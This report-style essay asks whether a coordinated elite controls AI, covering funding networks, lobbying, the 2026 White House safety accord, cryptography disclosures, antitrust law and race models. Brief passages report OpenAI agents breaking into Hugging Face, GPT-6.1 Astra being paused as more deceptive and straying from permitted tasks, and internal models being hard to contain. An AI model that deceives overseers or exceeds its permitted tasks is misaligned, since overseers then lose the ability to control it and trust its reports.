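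Pérez-Urbina then looked for essays, book chapters and opinion articles that these people had published since 2017. He studied two texts by each of the seven who had written most about AI and society: Altman, Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. He searched them for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He marked each sentence that supported or contradicted the doctrine, gave double weight to the most important ideas, and adjusted for length. Each text's score was its points for the doctrine minus its points against it.

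The typical text leaned moderately toward the doctrine. Ten of the 14 claimed both that technology will bring about a far better world and that it is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged some risk from AI but then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical solution. The exception, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no risks. Most of the writers became more enthusiastic over time.

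The differences were large, however. Andreessen's two texts strongly and one-sidedly favored technology, while a 2023 speech by Amodei about safety policy leaned heavily the other way. Pérez-Urbina concludes that the group is "not a monolithic bloc," and he found that its members' positions moved further apart after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

He also points out that 18 of the 19 did not sign a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, but this is weak evidence of a common view. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they could agree that AI was dangerous and still refuse to stop building it.

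The study cannot show what these people believe in private, and a chief executive's essay is partly advertising. It leaves out Musk and Hassabis because they had published nothing that met its rules for inclusion. The scores also depend on one researcher's judgment of each sentence. But if even public essays differ this much, a shared ideology is unlikely to coordinate these people's actions as a detailed plan would.

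### The network linked to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that a network linked to the movement was paying for AI advisers in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, had placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the institute's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

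Critics accused the network of steering Congress toward speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected the network would help particular companies. If the government required a license to build advanced AI, large companies could afford to apply and small ones might not. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, had joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work for Anthropic.

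Two months later Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI. This was a stronger charge than the one about fellows, because it connected the money to a particular policy.

The network's defenders reply that Congress badly needed people who understood AI and nobody else was offering to pay for them. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not direct its fellows' work. A fellow who reports to a member of Congress also has to give advice the member finds useful. But a funder can influence policy without giving instructions, by choosing people who already share its views.

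Any control this network had over AI policy was brief. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress has never passed an AI licensing law. The network's members also disagree about what companies should do. Some help build frontier models at Anthropic, while others think no company should build them.

### The investors and company heads around Trump

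The other network that critics often accuse of steering AI policy includes Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, Sacks, Musk, and officials who once worked for their firms. Vice President JD Vance also has ties to it. He worked at an investment firm that Thiel co-founded, and Thiel gave about $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025.

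Critics accuse these men of using the government to enrich themselves and one another. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with links to AI. Such companies could gain from the policies he was helping to write. Sacks dismissed the report, and his spokeswoman said the claim of a conflict of interest was false. He had sold many holdings, and government ethics lawyers had given him written permission to keep working on AI, though permission to work despite a conflict does not mean that he had none.

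Andreessen and Horowitz also describe their aims as public-spirited. In 2024 they published a "Little Tech" agenda, arguing that heavy regulation protects big companies from start-ups. Their stake in start-ups does not make the argument wrong.

Sacks has accused his opponents of much the same thing that critics accuse him of. In October 2025 he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that the company was frightening the government into writing rules that would hurt its competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic supported much of Trump's AI policy and that the safety law it had backed in California exempted smaller companies. People in each network say the other has captured the government, and both sides can point to real donations and job changes.

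The Trump network had more access than its rival in 2026, but donations did not guarantee the decisions its donors wanted. Musk and OpenAI took opposite sides over the May order on testing, and the June restrictions applied to OpenAI despite Brockman's $25 million donation.

### Opposing sides in the 2026 midterms

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. The 2026 congressional elections gave wealthy people in the industry another way to influence policy.

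In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political committee that wanted a single national AI policy instead of differing state laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta put about $65 million into separate committees that focused on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, had founded the wider Public First effort.

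Leading the Future had thus raised more than six times as much as its opponents received from Anthropic. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because these sums do not cover the whole campaign and some political non-profits do not have to name their donors.

Both sides had successes in the early primaries. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, narrowly won hers in March with help from a committee linked to Public First Action. In Illinois that month, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. These results don't show how many votes the money changed. Foushee was the incumbent and Bean was a former member of Congress, and a committee can improve its record by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway.

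By the November election, Congress had not passed the national standard that Leading the Future wanted. The Republicans who had tried hardest to override state laws then lost their majority. The group could still get its standard from the next Congress, since it supported candidates from both parties.

Campaign spending can also influence politicians it never targets, by frightening them. In 2024 Fairshake, a committee funded mainly by cryptocurrency companies and Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry who lost his seat. Other senators could see that the same might happen to them. If such fear keeps a legislator from proposing an AI law, it is a form of agenda control that election results won't show.

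The donations also show that ownership can be a poor guide to political loyalty. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 OpenAI's president and Anthropic paid for opposing political campaigns, so the same three companies had stakes in businesses on both sides. If these investments had made the companies part of a group with a joint plan, its members would probably not have spent so much money opposing each other.

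### What a map of ties can and cannot show

Ties add up quickly in a small industry. Suppose eight companies form 28 possible pairs, and each pair has a 30% chance of each of four kinds of tie: an investment, a supply contract, a former employee in common, and a shared lobbyist. If those chances are independent, a pair has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of having no tie, so about 21 of the 28 pairs would have at least one. A diagram of these ties would look alarming even if the companies had no shared plan.

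A map of these ties is still useful because it shows who could get a meeting with whom, who would profit from a decision, and who could most easily form a coordinated elite if they chose to. But maps of effective altruists and of Trump's allies would both show many connections, and the two groups want different things. A researcher who mapped only one group could easily conclude that its members controlled AI development.

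Proof of coordination would look more like the evidence against the companies that fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive, in the 1990s. An executive at the American company Archer Daniels Midland secretly recorded meetings for the FBI in which he and his colleagues agreed with Asian competitors on prices and on how much each company would sell. Archer Daniels Midland pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid a $100 million fine for its part in this and another price-fixing scheme.

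For AI, similar evidence might be a message in which rival executives and an official agreed on a policy before any of them announced it. Another sign would be a company giving up a profitable model because the others had promised to make up its losses, or a group cutting off chips to a member that broke an agreement. Ordinary contracts and donations would not be enough, because people can make them to serve their own interests.

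Nothing comparable to the lysine recordings has come to light about either network. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did make public some old emails among its founders, in which Musk, Altman and Brockman argue about who should control the company.

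## Rivalry and cooperation among the leading AI companies

Elon Musk has sued OpenAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have insulted each other in public. Yet on 29 September 2026 Musk signed the same one-page promise about AI safety as Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president. A coordinated elite could control AI only if its members' quarrels were fake or unimportant to the plan, but simple rivalry doesn't by itself explain the companies' agreements.

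### Lawsuits, hiring and public attacks

Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit purpose. In February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controlled the company. Sam Altman refused, and OpenAI countersued Musk for harassment. That September Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI separately, alleging that it had recruited xAI's engineers to get xAI's trade secrets.

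The companies also compete fiercely for staff. In mid-2025 Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory, and Altman said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to make Meta look desperate, and a Meta executive said that only a few senior people could expect such sums. Even so, companies with a joint plan could have saved money by agreeing not to recruit from one another. Silicon Valley firms have done this before. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees over such agreements.

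OpenAI and Anthropic's quarrel intensified in February 2026. Shortly after OpenAI said it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots, and Altman called the commercials dishonest. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products later that month, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman later admitted that this looked "opportunistic and sloppy." But he also opposed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

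Mutual dislike alone is weak evidence against a joint plan. Iran and Iraq both stayed in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, during their war from 1980 to 1988. AI companies have also done business with each other despite their feuds. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Musk's SpaceX.

Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. If Anthropic had privately agreed with those competitors on how fast to develop AI, it would have had much less reason to drop a promise that its customers and staff valued.

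### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The companies use this industry body to compare safety practices and support research. Its founders and several philanthropists set up a research fund of just over $10 million, less than a thousandth of the $13 billion Microsoft had promised to OpenAI.

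In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and dangerous new capabilities. This is useful because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the Forum cannot stop a member from training or releasing a model, and it has no authority over companies outside it. Neither xAI nor any Chinese company was among the six members that signed.

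Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies went further on their own in the summer of 2025 and ran safety tests on each other's public models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* says Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 model better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Companies rarely publish evidence that a competitor's product is better than their own, so the tests were probably more than a public relations exercise.

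The two companies were still competing, though. At the start of August, weeks before they published the results, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its Claude models for allegedly breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests.

### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord had more prominent signatories than the Forum and began much more casually. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported Mark Zuckerberg's part in it, and *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) retells the story with details from Politico. At a state dinner for Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and got the idea from their conversation. He discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives. Huang gathered support among those due to have lunch with Trump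 the following week. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

Trump signed the accord with Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch but did not sign. Smaller developers and Chinese companies did not sign it either.

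The signatories promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should cover what a model can do, how well it is aligned and whether it might hack other systems.

None of this was legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In July 2023, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta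 were among seven companies that promised the Biden White House that people inside and outside the company would test their models before release.

The accord had no dates until company representatives met Trump's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six companies then agreed to do:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
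|---|---|
| December 2026 | To give some of its own staff the job of watching over the safety of its models, to engage an outside auditor, and to say when it will introduce technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | To set basic in-house rules for those safeguards, and to try to convene an independent committee of its board that will check whether it is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also forms its own team and sets its own internal standards, so all six could keep their promises and still build AI in quite different ways. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors, which is a good question even though her firm sells AI audits.

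After the lunch, Huang told reporters that the companies were "moving together as one." At the same event, Amodei said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion." The companies had agreed to check their models but had not agreed on what to do if the checks found problems.

Someone who believes in elite control could reply that a promise drafted by an industry leader may have reduced the pressure for a law, which was more valuable to the signatories than a plan. Early that September, officials were considering two designs for an AI regulator, both run by industry, and Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about the proposal (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). Three weeks later he was circulating a voluntary accord. This looks like agenda control, and it is good evidence of Zuckerberg's personal influence.

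The accord is weaker evidence that the six companies wanted the same thing. Earlier that month OpenAI had asked for mandatory national requirements, and Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. The accord included neither, saying only that it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

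Banks, phones and websites use cryptography, a set of mathematical methods, to keep data private. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were almost alone in knowing of weaknesses in some of these methods.

AI companies had not always been secretive about such findings. In July, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The new findings concerned cryptography that people rely on now, and they became public in stages:

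1. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some "post-quantum" standards, which governments and companies are adopting to protect data from future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical. This was a different finding from the secret ones.
2. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive US systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited private disclosures by AI companies but did not say which methods were weak.
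3. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster move the same day, as Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports.
4. On 3 December a British cybersecurity official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He said his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
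5. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries.

According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Both planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had originally intended.

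The companies' statement includes no penalties for breaking these promises. Classification rules may bind some of the people involved more strictly, since US officials passed the discovery to Britain as classified information.

Most of the people the weaknesses might harm did not know the details. Some feared that widely used methods such as RSA were already broken, or that banks would be vulnerable within days, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Bitcoin's price plunged, although investors could not tell how serious the problem was. The six other companies that backed the government's advice on 2 December may not have known which methods were weak either.

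A good reason for this secrecy is that naming a weak method would tell attackers where to look before anyone had replaced it. Security researchers usually warn the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had an interest in how people understood the news. In the same statement, they argued against slowing legitimate cryptographic research. A slowdown would have limited their own work, and outsiders had to judge the companies' argument without seeing the findings.

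On this one matter, the two companies and a few officials came close to being a coordinated elite. They knew of one another, had a plan for what to tell the public, and could largely carry it out, although they had not handled their first announcements well. The White House shared the companies' statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the head of its AI task force. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes these coordinated statements as an effort to avoid repeating the confusion of the previous announcements.

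The plan covered disclosing a security problem and moving to safer methods. Anthropic and OpenAI did not agree to general limits on what their next models could do, although both said they were adding safeguards to keep models from helping with attacks on widely used cryptography. Each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing its own models. If two competitors can do that, a third may soon do it too, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones.

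### Why the companies have not agreed to slow down

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and called for "collective action" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By the end of September several developers had also called for slower work on frontier models, and Duball describes Amodei as the loudest of them.

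Antitrust law is one reason the many executives who want to slow down have not simply agreed to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. They judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

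An agreement among competitors to limit competition may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who undercut one another would design unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a profession could not exempt itself because it thought competition was dangerous.

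In an older case that is even closer to AI, the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their arrangement as joint research that would solve the problem sooner. They settled without admitting guilt. A regulator might reasonably wonder whether the members of a joint AI safety program were sharing safety research or avoiding competition.

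| What AI companies might do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company decides by itself to delay a model | Lawful |
| Several companies ask Congress for a rule that binds them all | Generally lawful, since the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961 |
| They warn each other about a security flaw | Usually lawful if they do not also discuss prices or launch plans |
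| They adopt a common safety test, and each decides what to do about the result | Often lawful, depending on the effect on competition |
| They agree that none will release a stronger model before a certain date | A serious legal risk, even if they do it for safety |
| Congress orders all of them to wait | Lawful for the companies to obey |

The White House's encouragement does not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, so his agency may be unlikely to sue over a pact the task force helped arrange. But customers can also sue and recover three times their losses.

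Antitrust law also makes the lack of a public pact weaker evidence against coordination, since companies that had made an illegal agreement would hide it, as the lysine producers did. But the law cannot fully explain the lack of a pact, because the companies are free to ask Congress together for one detailed rule on the pace of development. They have called for standards and caution in general terms, but as recently as June they still disagreed about how strict a national standard should be.

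A secret pact would also be hard to keep. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that members of a cartel are always tempted to cheat, so a cartel lasts only if they can detect cheating. To control the pace of AI development together, frontier AI companies would need to agree on a limit, detect violations, and punish them. Cloud companies could help with detection because they can see how much computing power Anthropic or OpenAI rents from them. They would have more trouble monitoring Google, which runs its models on its own chips.

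None of the three agreements includes such a limit. The Forum's members exchange warnings, the accord's signatories check their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated an announcement. Each company could do these things while competing as hard as ever to build the best model.

### Whether any one company has a single plan

A pact to slow down would also work only if each company's leaders could keep to it. In November 2023, OpenAI's leaders could not even agree on who should run the company.

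OpenAI's board then had six members and controlled the company through its non-profit parent. On Friday 17 November, four of them removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave few details. Even Microsoft learned of this only minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend the board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive in three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the employees' letter although he had voted to remove Altman. The company announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return, and most of the old board left.

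The crisis is strong evidence that no coordinated elite was running OpenAI at the time. It surprised the company's biggest investor, and OpenAI's main competitor turned down a chance to take it over. The employees could overrule the people with formal authority, partly because the company would have been worth little without them. But their letter doesn't prove that they agreed with Altman about AI. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale could have collapsed if he had not returned.

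At other companies, it is clearer who is in charge. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him, and Musk has firm control of SpaceX. Each man can set his company's course even if many employees disagree, and can sign an agreement and expect the company to keep it. This control does not give either man any say over the other companies.

OpenAI's staff and managers were still disagreeing about safety in 2026. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company ignored those concerns. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without suitable security checks.

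In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model," NPR reports.

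The decision shows that OpenAI's leaders could hold back a product even though that hurt the business. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to convince investors that they were growing fast, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). They also had to convince governments that their models were safe, so a delay may have helped OpenAI with governments while hurting it with investors. OpenAI did not announce that its rivals would also delay, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

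On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

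The report relies on insiders, and worried employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed the concern in its response, which makes the report more credible. The disagreement was also about whether to continue at all, a more basic question than any the three agreements between companies settled.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Internal-only use could also leave outsiders knowing even less about the most capable AI, because companies submit models to the government's voluntary review when preparing to release them.

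## Whether many uncoordinated developers make disaster more likely

Each frontier AI company judges for itself whether its next model is safe enough to train or release, because no coordinated elite can overrule it. A dangerous model can therefore be trained or released if just one company approves it. That seems to make a disaster more likely, but companies can also learn from one another's accidents, and under a single planner everyone would have to follow a mistaken decision.

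Researchers have mostly studied this question with mathematical models. In some models, well-meaning developers misjudge a danger. Others add a prize for finishing first, which gives developers a reason to take risks knowingly.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits soon became one of the country's most hated pests.

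Austin's rabbits are an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the actor who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens, even if the average actor judges it correctly.

Suppose five developers could each build the same dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. A single planner with the same skill would err 10% of the time, and a majority vote of the five would err only about 0.9% of the time, because at least three of them would have to be wrong.

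Bostrom and colleagues assume in this example that every actor wants only the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. A company that stands to profit from a release is probably more likely to fool itself into being too optimistic.

A careful developer could correct for the curse without consulting anyone, by considering that if it alone thinks the system is safe, everyone else must have seen something worrying. In one of the paper's examples, a project is worth doing if its true value is above 0, and estimates of that value are typically off by 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

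The unilateralist's curse can also stop good actions when any one actor can block them. An American safety bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good bill, the bill would fail 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Splitting decisions among many actors can therefore make it harder to pass a rule against a risky model, as well as making the model easier to launch.

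One objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. For AI, the kind of action also matters. An employee who wrongly warns the public about a model does some harm, but that harm is usually easier to undo than the harm from releasing a dangerous model.

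### When developers make the same mistake

Developers that use similar methods may misjudge the same system for the same reason. Suppose each developer still errs 10% of the time overall, but 5% of the time a flaw in a shared test makes them all err at once. Their other errors are independent.

| Who decides | Chance of going ahead if errors are independent | If half of each developer's errors are shared | If all errors are shared |
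|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five developers | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Any one of twenty developers | 88% | 68% | 10% |
| A majority of five developers | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because a fifth opinion that always matches the other four adds no further chance of error. But they weaken the remedy, a majority vote, even more. When half the errors are shared, the vote fails almost six times as often as when errors are independent.

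Developers' errors are likely to overlap somewhat, because staff move between the companies. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, base their model on the observation that developers increasingly use the same methods, so many AI systems can inherit the same flaws. The figures of 41% and 88%, which assume that developers each err 10% of the time and do so independently, are therefore probably too high.

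### A race to the precipice

Austin had no rival to beat. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled what rivalry adds. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety:

1. Chance gives each team a level of skill between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
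3. The team with the highest score, meaning its skill minus its safety, finishes first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 points if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its hostility toward that rival. A team with zero hostility doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with the maximum hostility of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

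The next step is to find the model's equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In one case, *n* teams have hostility *e* and a maximum skill of *m*, and none knows any team's skill, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d/m*. Each extra win is worth *s × e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *d/n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s = m/(e × n)*. If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

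With a maximum skill of 2 and full hostility, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the winner causes a disaster 60% of the time. Each added team lowers the other teams' chances of winning, so they have less to lose by making their own victory more dangerous. Hostility raises the danger because teams will accept more risk to keep a rival from winning.

The paper also works out what happens when teams know more. For a maximum skill of 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

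| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half hostility | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full hostility | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, half hostility | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's skill, the danger rises because the leading team can see that a rival is close and cut safety to stay ahead. If its lead is only 0.3 and hostility between teams is at its maximum, it cuts its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

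However, extra teams can make the race slightly safer when differences in skill matter much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. With a maximum skill of 4 and hostility at half its maximum, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is then more likely to be a highly skilled team that had no need to cut corners.

The result about information suggests that better briefings for officials may not always help. Every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, and the harmful information is about rivals. A senator who learns that AI systems are hard to control may become more cautious, but may want American companies to hurry after learning that a Chinese company is only three months behind.

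However, secrecy also has dangers. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and never react to what others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. If a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes an understanding to go slowly harder to sustain. AI models that companies keep for internal use could cause this problem.

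### Whether a shared danger slows the race

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that companies might not slow down even if a disaster would ruin all of them, because each would suffer the disaster no matter which of them caused it.

For example, suppose that powerful AI costs 10 to deploy and is worth 50 to the company that deploys it first if there is no disaster. It has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two companies 100. The company that goes first can expect to lose 35 (25 − 50 − 10), while a company that waits as its rival deploys the AI can expect to lose 50, so going first is better by 15. The size of the disaster doesn't affect this difference. If the disaster cost each company 200, the expected losses would be 85 and 100.

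Tan also shows how good intentions can make this worse. If the first company believes its own AI has only a 40% chance of causing a disaster, while its rival's still has a 50% chance, the advantage of going first rises from 15 to 30. With the worse disaster, it is 40. A company therefore has more reason to hurry if it fears AI more and trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals. If several companies each believe they are the safest, most of them must be wrong, which Tan connects to the unilateralist's curse.

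The argument depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If both companies could hold back, each would lose nothing instead of 35. Fudenberg and Koh study companies that can respond to each other's choices, and in their model the level of risk does matter. When the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, they might race or go slowly, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, going slowly remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not.

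At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did too. But a company may still want its rival to slow down first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when companies detect a rival's stop only after a delay, each would like to stop second, and that if detection is slow enough, neither may ever stop.

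The number of companies matters in newer models too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding companies shifts the industry's resources toward speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* resembles Tan's: a company would suffer from the catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

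But in this model, if one company convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors slow down as well. More money can also help when there are few companies, since they spend some of it on safety.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a race between companies to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In this race, each company considers only the part of the added danger that it would bear itself, but gets the full benefit of arriving early.

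| Who sets the pace | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
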